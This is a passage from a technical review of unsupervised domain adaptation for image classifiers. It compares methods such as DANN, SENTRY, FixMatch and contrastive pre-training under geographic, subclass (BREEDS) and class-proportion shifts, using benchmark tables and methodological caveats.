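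The evidence on subpopulation shift comes with numbers. Prabhu and colleagues had no labels for the different kinds of object within a class, so they estimated them:

1. They passed all source and target images of a class through a network pretrained on ImageNet and grouped images with similar features into clusters. For cleaning equipment, the clusters roughly matched brooms, vacuum cleaners, mops and other items.
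2. They calculated what share of each domain's images fell into each cluster. Brooms, for example, made up a much larger share in the target.
3. They measured the distance between the two sets of shares.

The distances were much larger than those between random halves of the same data, so the kinds of object change with geography. Prabhu and colleagues also found that SST tended to fall further behind the target-supervised model on classes whose mix of objects changed more. The correlation between a class's distance and this shortfall was 0.44 on the 40 most shifted classes of Dollar Street-DA and 0.39 on GeoYFCC-DA.

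Correlations of this size mean that the measured shift accounts for about 15 to 19 per cent of the variation between classes. With only 40 classes, the true correlation behind the measured 0.44 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.66. Class size may also explain some of the correlation. A class with few source photographs would have unreliable cluster shares, which can make its shift look large, and would also give the model fewer examples to learn from.

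Some Dollar Street classes pose a problem beyond an unfamiliar mix, because their labels describe what a household uses an object for. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". A model trained on European bedrooms has no visual reason to call a mat a bed. Chains of similar images are unlikely to connect the two, and self-training on confident predictions might spread the label "mat" or "carpet" instead. Prabhu and colleagues mention a related problem that they didn't study, where people in one country would call an object a chair and people in another a sofa.

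### Other explanations for the losses

Something other than geography could explain the negative results on GeoNet. Kalluri and colleagues ran each method with the settings recommended in its original paper, which its developers had chosen for other datasets. The ToAlign and MemSAC papers reported results on DomainNet, so the comparison favours DomainNet. Better settings might turn some of the losses on GeoNet into gains, particularly the small losses on GeoImNet.

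However, a team without target labels has no reliable way to find those settings. The GeoNet figures are a fair estimate of what it would get by following the published recipes, but they don't show the best the methods could achieve.

For adaptation from the USA to Asia in GeoPlaces, the unlabelled Asian images used for adaptation came from a tag search, while the Asian test images came from the human-labelled Places-205. The two sets could differ in class proportions, kinds of picture and how well the images fit their classes. If they do, a method that matched the tag-search images perfectly would be adapting to a different distribution from that of the test images.

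Adapting from Asia to the USA avoids the mismatch between unlabelled target images and test images, because both come from Places-205. All eight methods still fell below the source-only model, by 3.2 to 6.7 points, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation. However, the source labels in this direction come from the tag search, and some are probably wrong. On GeoImNet, where training and test images come from the same collection, most of the losses are smaller.

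In *Tell, Don't Show!*, Kalluri and colleagues tested six adaptation methods on GeoNet with a larger transformer. On both GeoImNet tasks and on GeoPlaces from Asia to the USA, five of the six beat the source-only model, by up to 5.7 points, so the uniformly negative results for ResNet-50 don't hold for every network. On GeoPlaces from the USA to Asia, only PMTrans beat it, with 46.18 per cent against 44.90. This is the one task whose target training and test images come from different collections, which suggests that the mismatch still matters with a stronger network.

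The same flaw exaggerates DANN's relative gain of −50 per cent. The target-supervised model learned Asian scenes from tag-search images, some of them probably mislabelled, and scored only 49.63 per cent. If it had reached the 56.35 per cent that the American model scored on American scenes, DANN's relative gain would have been −33 per cent for the same loss of 6.7 points.

The two studies are also hard to compare because GeoNet uses top-1 accuracy, while Prabhu and colleagues use the per-class average. On the shop's target of 900 mugs and 100 kettles, exact matching limits top-1 accuracy to 60 per cent, but the per-class average can still reach 78. Matching unequal class proportions can therefore lower top-1 accuracy much more than the per-class average, and GeoNet has long-tailed classes whose proportions differ widely between the domains. *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting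 for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (2024) uses the per-class average on both Dollar Street and GeoImNet for this reason, but its method adjusts text prompts and isn't one of the adaptation methods tested here.

Prabhu and colleagues also sampled source classes evenly for all their models, including the source-only one, and let the methods adapt to the whole target set, including the unlabelled test images. These choices probably helped the adapted models a little, but they don't explain why DANN gained nothing on either benchmark while SST gained on both. Self-training looks more promising than matching on this evidence, but SST has only been compared with the other methods on two fairly small datasets, and none of GeoNet's eight methods is a close equivalent.

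### Measuring the distance between countries

A user would like to know how severe a geographic shift is before collecting any labels, and the distance between two countries on a map is a poor guide. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better measure, GeoSpOT, based on optimal transport. Optimal transport pairs the items in one collection with those in another so that the average difference within pairs is as small as possible. Suppose two American photographs, A and B, are to be paired with two Brazilian ones, C and D. The difference is 0.1 between A and C, 0.2 between B and D, 0.6 between A and D, and 0.5 between B and C. Pairing A with C and B with D gives the smallest average difference, 0.15, which is the distance between the two collections.

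The cost of a pair depends on how different the images' features are and how different their locations are:

cost = w × feature difference + (1 − w) × location difference

The location difference can be the distance in kilometres. It can also be computed from the features that a network such as GeoCLIP, trained on geotagged photographs, produces from coordinates, so that two distant places with similar surroundings can count as close. The method needs no class labels, and with w = 0 it needs no images either.

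Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on many pairs of countries, training a classifier on images from one country and testing it on images from the other. For each pair, they calculated how much less accurate it was than a classifier trained on the second country, as a share of that classifier's accuracy. By the same formula, GeoNet's source-only model loses 39 per cent on GeoImNet when trained on the USA and tested on Asia. The table shows how closely the ranking of country pairs by distance matches their ranking by lost accuracy, where 1 means perfect agreement. GeoDE is a set of crowd-sourced photographs of 40 kinds of object, and FMoW-Wilds contains satellite images.

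| Basis of the distance | Geo-YFCC | GeoDE | FMoW-Wilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Image features | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| GeoCLIP locations | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Image features and GeoCLIP locations | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Distance in kilometres was the worst predictor of lost accuracy on all three datasets. The combined measure worked fairly well on Geo-YFCC, where it accounted for 56 per cent of the variation, but only weakly on GeoDE. GeoDE has similar numbers of images for each class and region, so its country pairs may differ less from one another, leaving less variation to predict.

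The distances can also help a user choose source countries. With a budget of 2,000 training images, Zhang and colleagues picked the countries that together were closest to the target. For Brazil, these included Argentina and Colombia but also France and Portugal. Models trained on the selected countries beat models trained on randomly chosen ones for all three targets shown (Brazil, China and the USA). For the USA, however, adding countries beyond Canada, the closest one, lowered accuracy.

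They trained only source-only models, however, so their results show how much accuracy falls when the country changes, but not whether the distances also predict where adaptation helps. *Quantifying geographic domain shift to decouple the geospatial transferability of human mobility* (2026) proposes a measure that also captures changes in how features are arranged in space. The measure was designed for data on people's movements and would need to be tested on photographs.

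Countries and continents may also be too coarse. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that income can make homes within one region differ more than homes in different regions, but they did not study this. *STAMP* (2026), which predicts how well pretrained models will do on new data without using that data, was tested on 1,600 Dollar Street images. The models it ranked highest improved on all income groups, but gained more accuracy on photographs from richer households. If adaptation behaves the same way, a gain averaged over all of Asia, Africa and South America could come mostly from homes that already resemble the source.

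## Do the gains survive subclasses absent from the labelled data?

Photographs from two countries differ in their surroundings, the design of objects and class proportions, so it is hard to tell which difference makes an adaptation method fail. The BREEDS datasets change only the subclasses within each class. Source and target have the same classes in nearly the same proportions, and all the photographs come from ImageNet.

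Adaptation helps on these datasets. In the studies below, the best self-training results are 16 to 20 points above their source-only models. Contrastive pre-training gains 9 to 12 points, and distribution matching mostly gains 4 to 8. These gains depend a good deal on the starting weights and on when training stops.

### How BREEDS divides up ImageNet

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) starts from the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, which has many narrow classes, such as "papillon" and "bloodhound" rather than "dog". It groups several of these classes under one broad label, a superclass, so each photograph's original label becomes its subclass label.

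To group ImageNet's classes, Santurkar and colleagues edited WordNet by hand. WordNet is a database that arranges the meanings of English words in a hierarchy, and ImageNet's classes belong to it. It puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", and an entry's depth is a poor guide to its breadth, since the part under "dog" is 25 times as large as the part under "cat". Some entries also have several parents, which would make classes overlap. Santurkar and colleagues deleted abstract entries, moved others so that entries of similar breadth sit at the same depth, and left each entry with one parent. They also dropped some ImageNet classes that did not fit.

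A program then creates each dataset:

1. It takes every entry at a chosen depth as a superclass.
2. It draws the same number of ImageNet classes at random from each superclass, and skips superclasses that have too few.
3. It assigns half of these subclasses to the source and half to the target, again at random.

In the Living-17 dataset, the superclass "dog" contains large bloodhounds and small, flat-faced Pekinese in the source, and large white Great Pyrenees and tiny papillons with fringed ears in the target. A model that learns from the source breeds has to recognise the target breeds as dogs and distinguish them from wolves and foxes, which are separate superclasses.

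| Dataset | Superclasses | Subclasses in each, source + target | Example of a superclass, source → target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 10 + 10 | Garment: trench coat, jersey, bikini and seven more → lab coat, apron, sweatshirt and seven more |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 4 + 4 | Tableware: mixing bowl, water jug, beer glass, water bottle → goblet, wine bottle, coffee mug, plate |
| Living-17 | 17 | 2 + 2 | Bear: sloth bear, American black bear → polar bear, brown bear |
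| Non-living-26 | 26 | 2 + 2 | Timepiece: digital watch, stopwatch → parking meter, digital clock |

The severity of the shift varies between superclasses. In Non-living-26, the computers barely change, going from laptops and desktops to notebooks and hand-held models, while the roofs go from domes and vaults to thatch and tiles. A few groups are odd; Entity-30's "footwear", for example, includes a swimming costume and knee pads.

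The datasets keep ImageNet's split between training and validation photographs. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so the target test set of Living-17 has 1,700 images, and one percentage point of accuracy equals 17 photographs. Every superclass has the same number of test images, so top-1 accuracy equals the per-class average.

### How far accuracy falls

Santurkar and colleagues trained several standard networks on the source subclasses and tested them on both domains. The table gives their results for ResNet-50. The last column is target accuracy after they retrained only the last layer on labelled target photographs.

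| Dataset | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Drop | Target, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 79.3 |
| Entity-30 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 38.1 | 77.6 |
| Living-17 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 34.2 | 86.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 46.3 | 76.6 |

Retraining the last layer recovers between 58 and 81 per cent of the drop in accuracy. These figures are slightly too high because Santurkar and colleagues chose the learning rate by test accuracy. The network's features still evidently separate papillons from foxes fairly well, although it was not trained on papillons. Much of the error comes from the last layer's boundaries, which are fitted to the source breeds, so an adaptation method has useful features to build on. Networks trained entirely on target labels did better still, so some of the error also comes from the features.

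The choice of split also matters. Besides random splits, Santurkar and colleagues made easier ones, where source and target subclasses are close in the class hierarchy, and harder ones, where they are far apart. Source accuracy stayed about the same, but target accuracy was considerably lower on the harder splits. Two studies that each generate their own random Entity-30 split may therefore face problems of different difficulty.

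People cope much better with the change. Santurkar and colleagues showed crowd workers 20 source photographs from each of two superclasses, without naming them, and asked them to assign 12 new photographs to one of the two. The workers were only slightly less accurate on target photographs than on source photographs, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. A two-way choice is much easier than a choice among 30 classes, so Santurkar and colleagues gave their best network, a DenseNet-121, the same kind of two-way choice. It was more accurate than the workers on source photographs but less accurate on target photographs.

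This shows that the target photographs belong with their source groups in a way people can see. The comparison with the network is less fair than it looks, though. Hiding the group names stops workers from matching pictures to a word, but most adults have already seen many breeds of dog, while the network has been shown only two.

### What robustness training changes

Some training methods make networks less sensitive to altered images without using any target data. Santurkar and colleagues tested four of them:

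- adversarial training, which trains on images with small changes chosen to fool the network;
- erase noise, which blanks out random blocks;
- Gaussian noise, which adds random speckle;
- stylised training, which repaints the images in other textures so that the network has to rely on shape.

None of them helped much. The milder of two strengths of adversarial training changed ResNet-50's target accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.8 points across the four datasets. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were ±1.2 to ±2.4 points, so these changes could be noise. Erase noise did slightly better on a ResNet-18, with gains of 1.3 to 1.4 points on three datasets and none on Entity-30.

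On Living-17, stylised training lowered the ResNet-18's target accuracy from 58.2 per cent to 44.0, and Gaussian noise lowered it to 46.2. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture is an important feature in these tasks, which would make sense for animals with fur and scales. They did not tune the methods exhaustively, and weaker noise might have reduced accuracy less.

Adversarial training improved the features a little. After the last layer was retrained on target labels, the ResNet-50 scored 87.2 per cent on Living-17 with adversarial training and 86.0 without it. On Non-living-26, the scores were 78.8 and 76.6. Users without target labels can't get this gain because they can't do the retraining.

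### Pretrained weights that already know the subclasses

The usual labelled ImageNet pretraining gives away part of the answer on BREEDS, because every target subclass is itself an ImageNet class:

1. In pretraining, the network sees more than a thousand photographs labelled "papillon" and learns features that tell papillons from 999 other classes.
2. The researcher replaces the last layer with one that has 17 outputs and trains on bloodhounds, Pekinese and the other source subclasses.
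3. The researcher tests the network on new photographs of papillons and reports its accuracy on an "unseen" breed.

This network has learned from labels what a papillon looks like, but not that a papillon is a dog. The test then measures whether it can connect a familiar breed with a new word. An adaptation method would gain a second advantage, since the network has already fitted the labels of the "unlabelled" target photographs. VisDA has a similar problem, but its overlap with ImageNet is partial, while the overlap here is complete.

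The leak would raise the scores of both source-only and adapted models, so the measured gain from adaptation could be too large or too small. The studies below avoid this problem in different ways, all starting without ImageNet's labels.

| Study | What the network learned from before adaptation |
|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues (no adaptation) | Labelled source photographs, apparently from random weights |
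| Cai and colleagues, DANN and MDD | All of ImageNet's training photographs without labels |
| Cai and colleagues, FixMatch | All of ImageNet's training photographs without labels, then labelled source photographs |
| Shen and colleagues, DANN and SENTRY | Labelled source photographs only |
| Shen and colleagues, contrastive pre-training | Source and target photographs without labels |
| HaoChen and colleagues | Source and target photographs without labels |

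Cai and colleagues pretrain their "source-only" model on target photographs without labels, whereas a strict source-only model uses no target photographs. Shen and colleagues use almost the same recipe, unlabelled pretraining followed by training on source labels, but count it as an adaptation method. A gain over the baseline therefore means something different in the two studies.

### FixMatch against matching on Entity-30

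Cai and colleagues compared DANN, MDD and FixMatch on a version of Entity-30 with 157,487 labelled source photographs and 150,341 unlabelled target photographs. Every network was a ResNet-50 with weights from SwAV, a contrastive method that clusters images and trains the network to put altered copies of one image in the same cluster. They chose SwAV because label spreading needs related subclasses to lie close together. Altering a photograph of a poodle and one of a labrador may never produce the same image, but the two photographs can still have similar features.

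| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Gain on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 91.91 ± 0.23 | 56.73 ± 0.32 | |
| DANN | 92.81 ± 0.50 | 61.03 ± 4.63 | +4.3 |
| MDD | 92.67 ± 0.54 | 63.95 ± 0.28 | +7.2 |
| FixMatch | 90.87 ± 0.15 | 72.60 ± 0.51 | +15.9 |

There is no target-supervised score for these networks, but a random split should make the two domains about equally hard, so the source accuracy of 91.9 per cent can stand in for it. On that rough basis, FixMatch closes 45 per cent of the gap, MDD 21 per cent and DANN 12 per cent. DANN's result is also uncertain because the standard deviation across its three runs was larger than its gain.

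FixMatch trained for 30 passes through the data on top of the 30 that had produced the source-only model, while DANN and MDD trained for 30. Cai and colleagues also tried three weights for FixMatch's loss on unlabelled images but left DANN and MDD at their default settings. These advantages probably don't fully explain FixMatch's 8.7-point lead over MDD.

Part of the gain comes from distribution alignment, an added step that steers predictions towards the class proportions of the labelled data. Without it, FixMatch scored 68.5 per cent, still 4.6 points above MDD. This step suits Entity-30 well because the classes are about equally common in both domains.

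Source accuracy was a poor guide to choosing among these methods. FixMatch had the lowest source accuracy of the four and DANN the highest, so choosing by source accuracy would have meant picking a model 11.6 points worse on the target.

### SENTRY and contrastive pre-training

Shen and colleagues tested DANN, SENTRY and contrastive pre-training on Living-17 and Entity-30. They ran DANN and SENTRY twice, once with each method's usual image augmentations and once with SwAV's stronger ones. The table gives target accuracy.

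| Method | Living-17, usual | Living-17, strong | Entity-30, usual | Entity-30, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 60.17 | 63.29 | 52.68 | 52.52 |
| DANN | 65.59 | 71.29 | 57.45 | 57.52 |
| SENTRY | 75.53 | 74.53 | 56.10 | 58.90 |
| Contrastive pre-training | | 75.12 | | 62.03 |

All three methods beat the source-only model on both datasets. On Living-17, SENTRY leads contrastive pre-training by 0.41 points, or seven photographs, so the two are effectively tied. On Entity-30, contrastive pre-training leads SENTRY by 3.1 points and DANN by 4.5.

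The gain comes from the target photographs. When Shen and colleagues pre-trained SwAV on source photographs alone, the model scored 62.7 per cent on Living-17 and 52.3 on Entity-30, no better than ordinary source-only training with the same alterations. Pre-training on target photographs alone gave 70.4 and 60.3, and using both gave the 75.1 and 62.0 in the table. Few experiments in the field separate the effects of the training recipe and the target data as clearly.

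Unlabelled photographs from outside the two domains helped further. Pre-training once on a larger collection that contained both domains raised SwAV to 82.0 per cent on Living-17 and 65.9 on Entity-30. Two other contrastive-style methods, using weights their developers had trained on unlabelled ImageNet, scored 83.1 and 85.1 on Living-17. These models were trained on a great many photographs that closely resemble the target. A shop with a few thousand snapshots from customers could not do the same.

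Comparisons with SENTRY depend on how long it trains and when it stops. In the table above, DANN and SENTRY start from a source-only model trained for about 500 passes, and the results come from the last checkpoint. Shen and colleagues also tried stopping at the checkpoint with the best source accuracy. In another test, they started both methods from a much shorter source-only run, so that they used roughly as much computation as pre-training. The next table gives the results with the usual alterations.

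| Method and dataset | Last checkpoint | Best source accuracy | Smaller budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN, Living-17 | 65.59 | 67.41 | 65.65 |
| SENTRY, Living-17 | 75.53 | 79.24 | 60.65 |
| DANN, Entity-30 | 57.45 | 53.30 | 55.93 |
| SENTRY, Entity-30 | 56.10 | 63.45 | 54.71 |

Stopping training based on source accuracy raises SENTRY above contrastive pre-training on both datasets, by 4.1 and 1.4 points. This rule needs no target labels, and SENTRY scored at most 0.7 points lower than when stopped at the best target accuracy. On one of these datasets, Entity-30, the same rule worked badly for DANN, which lost 4 points and kept a gain of only 0.6 points over the source-only model.

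The smaller budget reduced SENTRY's accuracy far more. On Living-17 it fell by 14.9 points, to within half a point of the source-only model, although the caption to these results puts the drops at no more than 2.5 points. Shen and colleagues explain that SENTRY was developed with ImageNet weights and needs a reasonably accurate initial model. This is consistent with how self-training works, since a weak initial model produces poor pseudo-labels. DANN's accuracy barely changed on Living-17 and fell by 1.5 points on Entity-30.

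The tuning also favoured DANN and SENTRY, because Shen and colleagues chose their learning rates by accuracy on the target test set. They set SwAV's hyperparameters once, from its training loss on Living-17, without labels. The contrastive pre-training results are therefore the easiest of the three for a real user to reproduce.

### A better last layer on the same features

HaoChen and colleagues changed only the final step. They pre-trained a network on unlabelled source and target photographs, froze it, and fitted two kinds of linear classifier to the source labels. The usual choice is a linear probe, which adjusts its weights to separate the source classes as well as possible. Their alternative, preconditioned feature averaging, does no such fitting:

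1. Average the features of the source images in each class, to get one vector b for each class.
2. Compute a matrix Σ, the average of f × fᵀ over all unlabelled images, where f is an image's feature vector. It records how strongly the features vary.
3. Give an image the class with the largest score f · Σᵗ⁻¹b, where t is a whole number chosen in advance.

With t = 1, the matrix has no effect, and the method compares an image with each class average. With t = 2, the method gives more weight to features that vary a lot across the unlabelled images.

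An invented example with two features shows why that can help. Suppose the source dogs average (1, 0.3) and the source cats (−1, −0.3), and the matrix has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second feature varies little. A papillon has features (0.2, −0.8). With t = 1, its score is 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04 for "dog" and 0.04 for "cat", so the classifier calls it a cat. With t = 2, the second feature counts a tenth as much. The scores become 0.18 for "dog" and −0.18 for "cat", so the classifier correctly calls it a dog.

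| Classifier on the same features | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 54.7 | 46.4 |
| Feature averaging, t = 1 | 67.4 | 62.3 |
| Feature averaging, t = 2 | 72.0 | 65.1 |

The gains of 17.3 and 18.7 points are large for a change that adds no target labels and no further training of the network, but they are measured against a weak baseline. The linear probe scored 54.7 per cent on Living-17, below the 60 to 63 per cent of Shen and colleagues' ordinary source-only models, and it was also below them on Entity-30. Compared with those models, feature averaging gains about 9 points on Living-17 and 12 on Entity-30, close to the gains from contrastive pre-training with a conventional classifier.

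The linear probe was more accurate on the source but much worse on the target. It probably uses any feature that separates bloodhounds from cats, including some that don't hold for other breeds. HaoChen and colleagues tested only two values of t. Their theory puts an upper limit on t, but the limit depends on how strongly the classes of the two domains connect, which a user without target labels can't measure.

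### Combining contrastive features with self-training

Cai and colleagues had in effect combined the two approaches by starting FixMatch from SwAV features. Their method reached 72.6 per cent on Entity-30, compared with 62.0 for the contrastive training of Shen and colleagues (65.9 with extra photographs). SENTRY without such features reached at most 64.1, even when target accuracy was used to decide when to stop training. The two approaches may well complement each other, with contrastive training bringing related subclasses close together and self-training then extending the labels to the unlabelled subclasses.

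The size of the extra benefit is uncertain. Cai and colleagues compared FixMatch with a source-only model that scored 56.7 per cent after they trained every layer on the source labels. Shen and colleagues reached 65.9 per cent on Entity-30 by freezing their SwAV features and training only a linear classifier. Training all the layers may have overwritten features that were useful for the target. FixMatch's lead would be 6.7 points over the frozen-feature score instead of 15.9, although the two studies may have used different subclasses. Cai and colleagues did not run FixMatch from random weights, so their results don't show how much of its accuracy depends on SwAV.

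### Why this shift is milder than a change of country

Accuracy drops by 29 to 46 points on BREEDS for a ResNet-50, compared with about 20 points on GeoNet. Yet with the same architecture, DANN gains several points on BREEDS and loses 2 to 7 on GeoNet. BREEDS is mild in other respects, which seem to matter more for adaptation than the size of the drop.

Class proportions are nearly equal in source and target, so the lower bound on the error of matched features is close to zero. The unlabelled target photographs come from the same collection as the test photographs, with the same kind of labelling. Entity-30 also has many more of them, about 5,000 per class compared with about 115 per class from Asia in GeoImNet. Label spreading and contrastive pre-training depend on dense groups of similar images, and a class with 115 photographs, some of them taken in unfamiliar surroundings, may not form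 one.

The methods that did best on BREEDS were not among the eight in GeoNet's original tests, so part of the contrast could also come from the choice of methods. These three adaptation studies cover only Living-17 and Entity-30. Non-living-26, where the source-only model does worst, would be a harder test. It is much more difficult to imagine a chain of photographs from a dome to a thatched roof than from a grey fox to a kit fox.

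## Do the gains survive long-tailed and shifted class proportions?

The BREEDS datasets keep class proportions nearly equal in source and target, which suits distribution matching. *Asymmetric Co-Training for Source-Free Few-Shot Domain Adaptation* (2025) charts the class proportions of three benchmarks. Office-31 has roughly balanced classes in every domain, but the proportions in Terra, a set of wildlife-camera photographs, shift a lot between domains. A dataset is long-tailed when a few classes have most of the images and many classes have very few.

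When class proportions change along with appearance, many methods still outperform the source-only model if the change is moderate. Under severe changes most of them no longer do, and two simple corrections recover part of the lost gain.

### Test sets with long tails

Tan, Peng and Saenko (2019), in *Class-imbalanced Domain Adaptation*, set up 22 tasks from digits, Office-Home and DomainNet. For the digits and Office-Home, they discarded images until both domains had a long tail, with the classes in opposite order, so that the most common classes in the source are the rarest in the target. They call this RS-UT, for "reversely-unbalanced source" and "unbalanced target". Office-Home's Art domain was too small to thin out, so Office-Home has six tasks, between the other three domains.

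Tan and colleagues chose 40 common classes from DomainNet's photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches because many labels in the other classes are wrong. They left the class proportions alone because these already differed between domains. The 12 resulting tasks have a natural label shift that is milder than the one in RS-UT.

All the scores are per-class averages, so a model can't do well by ignoring the rare classes. Every method also trained on source batches with about the same number of images from each class, which requires only source labels. From USPS to MNIST, this balancing raised DANN's score from 42.8 to 77.3 per cent and the source-only model's from 71.4 to 75.3, so DANN went from far below the source-only model to slightly above it. Balancing didn't always help, however. On DomainNet's photograph-to-sketch task, it raised DANN's score by 3.7 points but lowered DAN's by 6.3.

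*Implicit Class-Conditioned Domain Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports the same effect for MDD on Office-Home RS-UT, where balancing the source alone raised accuracy from 55.4 to 58.5 per cent.

On the digits, eight of the ten existing methods that Tan and colleagues tested averaged less than the source-only model. DANN, at 76.0 per cent against 74.8, was one of the two exceptions. On Office-Home, four of the ten fall below the source-only model when the averages are recalculated from the scores for the six tasks. Tan and colleagues count seven, but some of their printed averages don't match the task scores. DAN, for example, has a printed average of 45.0, while its task scores average 52.0, just above the source-only model's 51.6.

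These comparisons were fairly favorable to the matching methods. Tan and colleagues tuned them on one DomainNet task to match features less strongly, and report that many did much worse with their original settings.

### DANN and SENTRY on the two test sets

Prabhu and colleagues used the same DomainNet subset and Office-Home RS-UT to test SENTRY, the self-training method that checks predictions by a vote among altered copies of each image. The table gives per-class average accuracy over the 12 DomainNet tasks and the six Office-Home tasks. F-DANN is Wu and colleagues' relaxed form of matching, and InstaPBM is a self-training method that also rewards varied predictions.

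| Method | DomainNet, 40 classes | Office-Home RS-UT |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 66.80 | 54.39 |
| MCD | 65.42 | 45.94 |
| DAN | 67.07 | 52.90 |
| F-DANN | 69.52 | 53.88 |
| DANN | 74.46 | 56.91 |
| InstaPBM | 77.84 | 58.90 |
| SENTRY | 81.39 | 65.25 |

DANN and SENTRY both gain less under the reversed tails of Office-Home RS-UT than on DomainNet. DANN gains 2.5 points on RS-UT and 7.7 on DomainNet, while SENTRY gains 10.9 and 14.6. Seven of the twelve rival methods fall below the source-only model on RS-UT, compared with three on DomainNet. The comparison has no target-supervised scores, so relative gains can't be calculated.

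MCD's 65.4 per cent on DomainNet is a gain over the source-only baseline of Tan and colleagues (62.5 per cent) but negative transfer against that of Prabhu and colleagues (66.8 per cent). Prabhu and colleagues apparently copied the older methods' scores from the earlier paper, since the scores are identical, but they trained their own source-only model. It scored higher, probably because they gave it SENTRY's modified last layer. SENTRY shares its network with this newer baseline, so its gain over that baseline is a fair comparison.

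Wu and colleagues designed F-DANN for unequal class proportions, but it trails ordinary DANN on both test sets, which is disappointing for the theory. A poor choice of β may explain the result, since the right value depends on target proportions that a user doesn't know. Tan and colleagues also wrote their own version of the method, which may have affected the result.

SENTRY could still improve a lot on RS-UT. On the task from real-world photographs to clip art, it scored 56.8 per cent, but the score rose to 80.1 when Prabhu and colleagues used true target labels to decide which predictions to trust. The same substitution raised the score by only about 7 points on DomainNet's clip-art-to-sketch task. Pseudo-labels are evidently much less reliable when classes that are common in the target are rare in the source.

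Later work still uses these two test sets. For example, *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) uses both to test a method that estimates the target's class proportions from pseudo-labels with confidence above 0.5.

Newer papers use other data or other measures. *LLMs-based Augmentation for Domain Adaptation in Long-tailed Food Datasets* (2025) adds text that a language model writes about food photographs. Accuracy on the rare classes was 18 to 29 per cent higher than with source-only training. The number of source images in a class made no visible difference, which the paper attributes to the consistency of the generated text. *SPA++* (2025) includes long-tailed tests on several Office-Home domains at once, in which techniques designed for long tails in a single domain improved accuracy in most cases.

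*Learning Fair Domain Adaptation with Virtual Label Distribution* (2026) focuses on the worst-performing classes rather than average accuracy. In its opening example, the five worst classes average 20.3 per cent accuracy, which a good overall score could hide. To address this, it weights each class based on its share of the target pseudo-labels and updates the weights at the start of every pass through the data.

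### Imbalance in steps

The RS-UT results don't separate the effect of class proportions from the change in appearance. Prabhu and colleagues tried to separate the two with SVHN as the source and MNIST as the target. They made four versions of the unlabelled MNIST training set, each with about 14,500 images, and varied only the imbalance factor (the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest). They used the same MNIST test set for all four.

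| Method | Factor 1 | Factor 20 | Factor 50 | Factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| MMD | 53.4 | 56.7 | 56.2 | 55.1 |
| DANN | 68.0 | 71.5 | 66.9 | 60.6 |
| InstaPBM | 90.7 | 77.9 | 68.9 | 65.9 |
| SENTRY | 92.9 | 93.9 | 85.6 | 85.6 |

At an imbalance factor of 100, DANN falls 7.5 points below the source-only model. InstaPBM's gain of 22.6 points turns into a small loss, so imbalance also hurts methods that don't match features. SENTRY still gains 17.5 points. MMD is about 15 points below the source-only model even when the classes are balanced, so its failure here has some other cause.

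Tan and colleagues ran a similar test from USPS to MNIST, shifting the class proportions in steps from balanced to fully reversed long tails. MCD's accuracy fell from 91.5 to 77.2 per cent. Their own method, COAL, moves class prototypes towards the target and trains on the most confident pseudo-labels of each class. Its accuracy fell only from 93.4 to 88.1 per cent.

### How RLSbench varies the proportions

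Garg and colleagues ran this kind of test on a much larger scale in RLSbench. They used 14 datasets (11 of images, two of tables and one of text) and paired each source with several targets, for 56 pairs in total. The image datasets include Office-Home, DomainNet, VisDA, all four BREEDS datasets, satellite photographs and tumour slides from different hospitals. Some targets are held-out data from the source domain, so only the class proportions change.

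For every pair, they left the source unchanged and resampled the target, because a developer can often choose the training data but has little control over the data the model receives in use. They drew the target class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of shares that add up to 1. The distribution's parameters are the original class shares multiplied by a number α, and a smaller α lets the draws stray further from the original proportions. With α = 10 the draws tend to stay closer, and with α = 0.5 they are extreme.

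If the target originally has equal numbers of mugs and kettles, the share of mugs at α = 10 typically differs from 50 per cent by about 15 points. At α = 0.5, one class has less than a tenth of the images in roughly six draws out of ten.

Garg and colleagues expanded 56 source-target pairs to 560 by using the unaltered class proportions and two random draws at each of four values of α (10, 3, 1 and 0.5). They tested 13 adaptation methods on these pairs, training over 30,000 models. The methods fall into matching methods such as DANN, CDAN and MCD, self-training methods such as FixMatch, Noisy Student and SENTRY, and test-time methods such as TENT. TENT adjusts a few parameters of a trained source model, while the simpler BN-adapt only recalculates the network's normalisation statistics on target images.

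This study's rules were stricter than those in most of the studies above. All methods and the main source-only model used the same network and, for images, the same strong augmentations. The study chose learning rates by the source-only model's accuracy on held-out source data and took the other settings from the original papers. It also used held-out source accuracy to decide when to stop training. A user without target labels could follow the same procedure.

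### Results without correction

When the class proportions were unchanged or shifted only mildly, the adaptation methods often beat the source-only model. All of them performed worse as the shift became more severe (α = 1, then 0.5), and at 0.5 most image methods scored lower on average than the source-only model. These included FixMatch and TENT, which, unlike DANN, don't match features between the two domains. Label spreading is in theory less sensitive to class proportions, but a network that trains on its own predictions can still drift towards the wrong mix of classes.

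Noisy Student was the only method that stayed above the source-only model at α = 0.5. It may have been safe partly because it changed the results so little. It averaged 69.7 per cent over all image datasets and levels of shift, against 68.9 for the source-only model, and scored 53.5 against 53.4 on VisDA.

### Resampling and reweighting

Garg and colleagues then added two corrections, which work with almost any adaptation method. Neither correction is new, as they acknowledge, but they believe they were the first to combine them and test the combination widely. The procedure runs as follows:

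1. Sample the source data so that every class appears equally often.
2. Before each pass through the data, predict a class for every target image.
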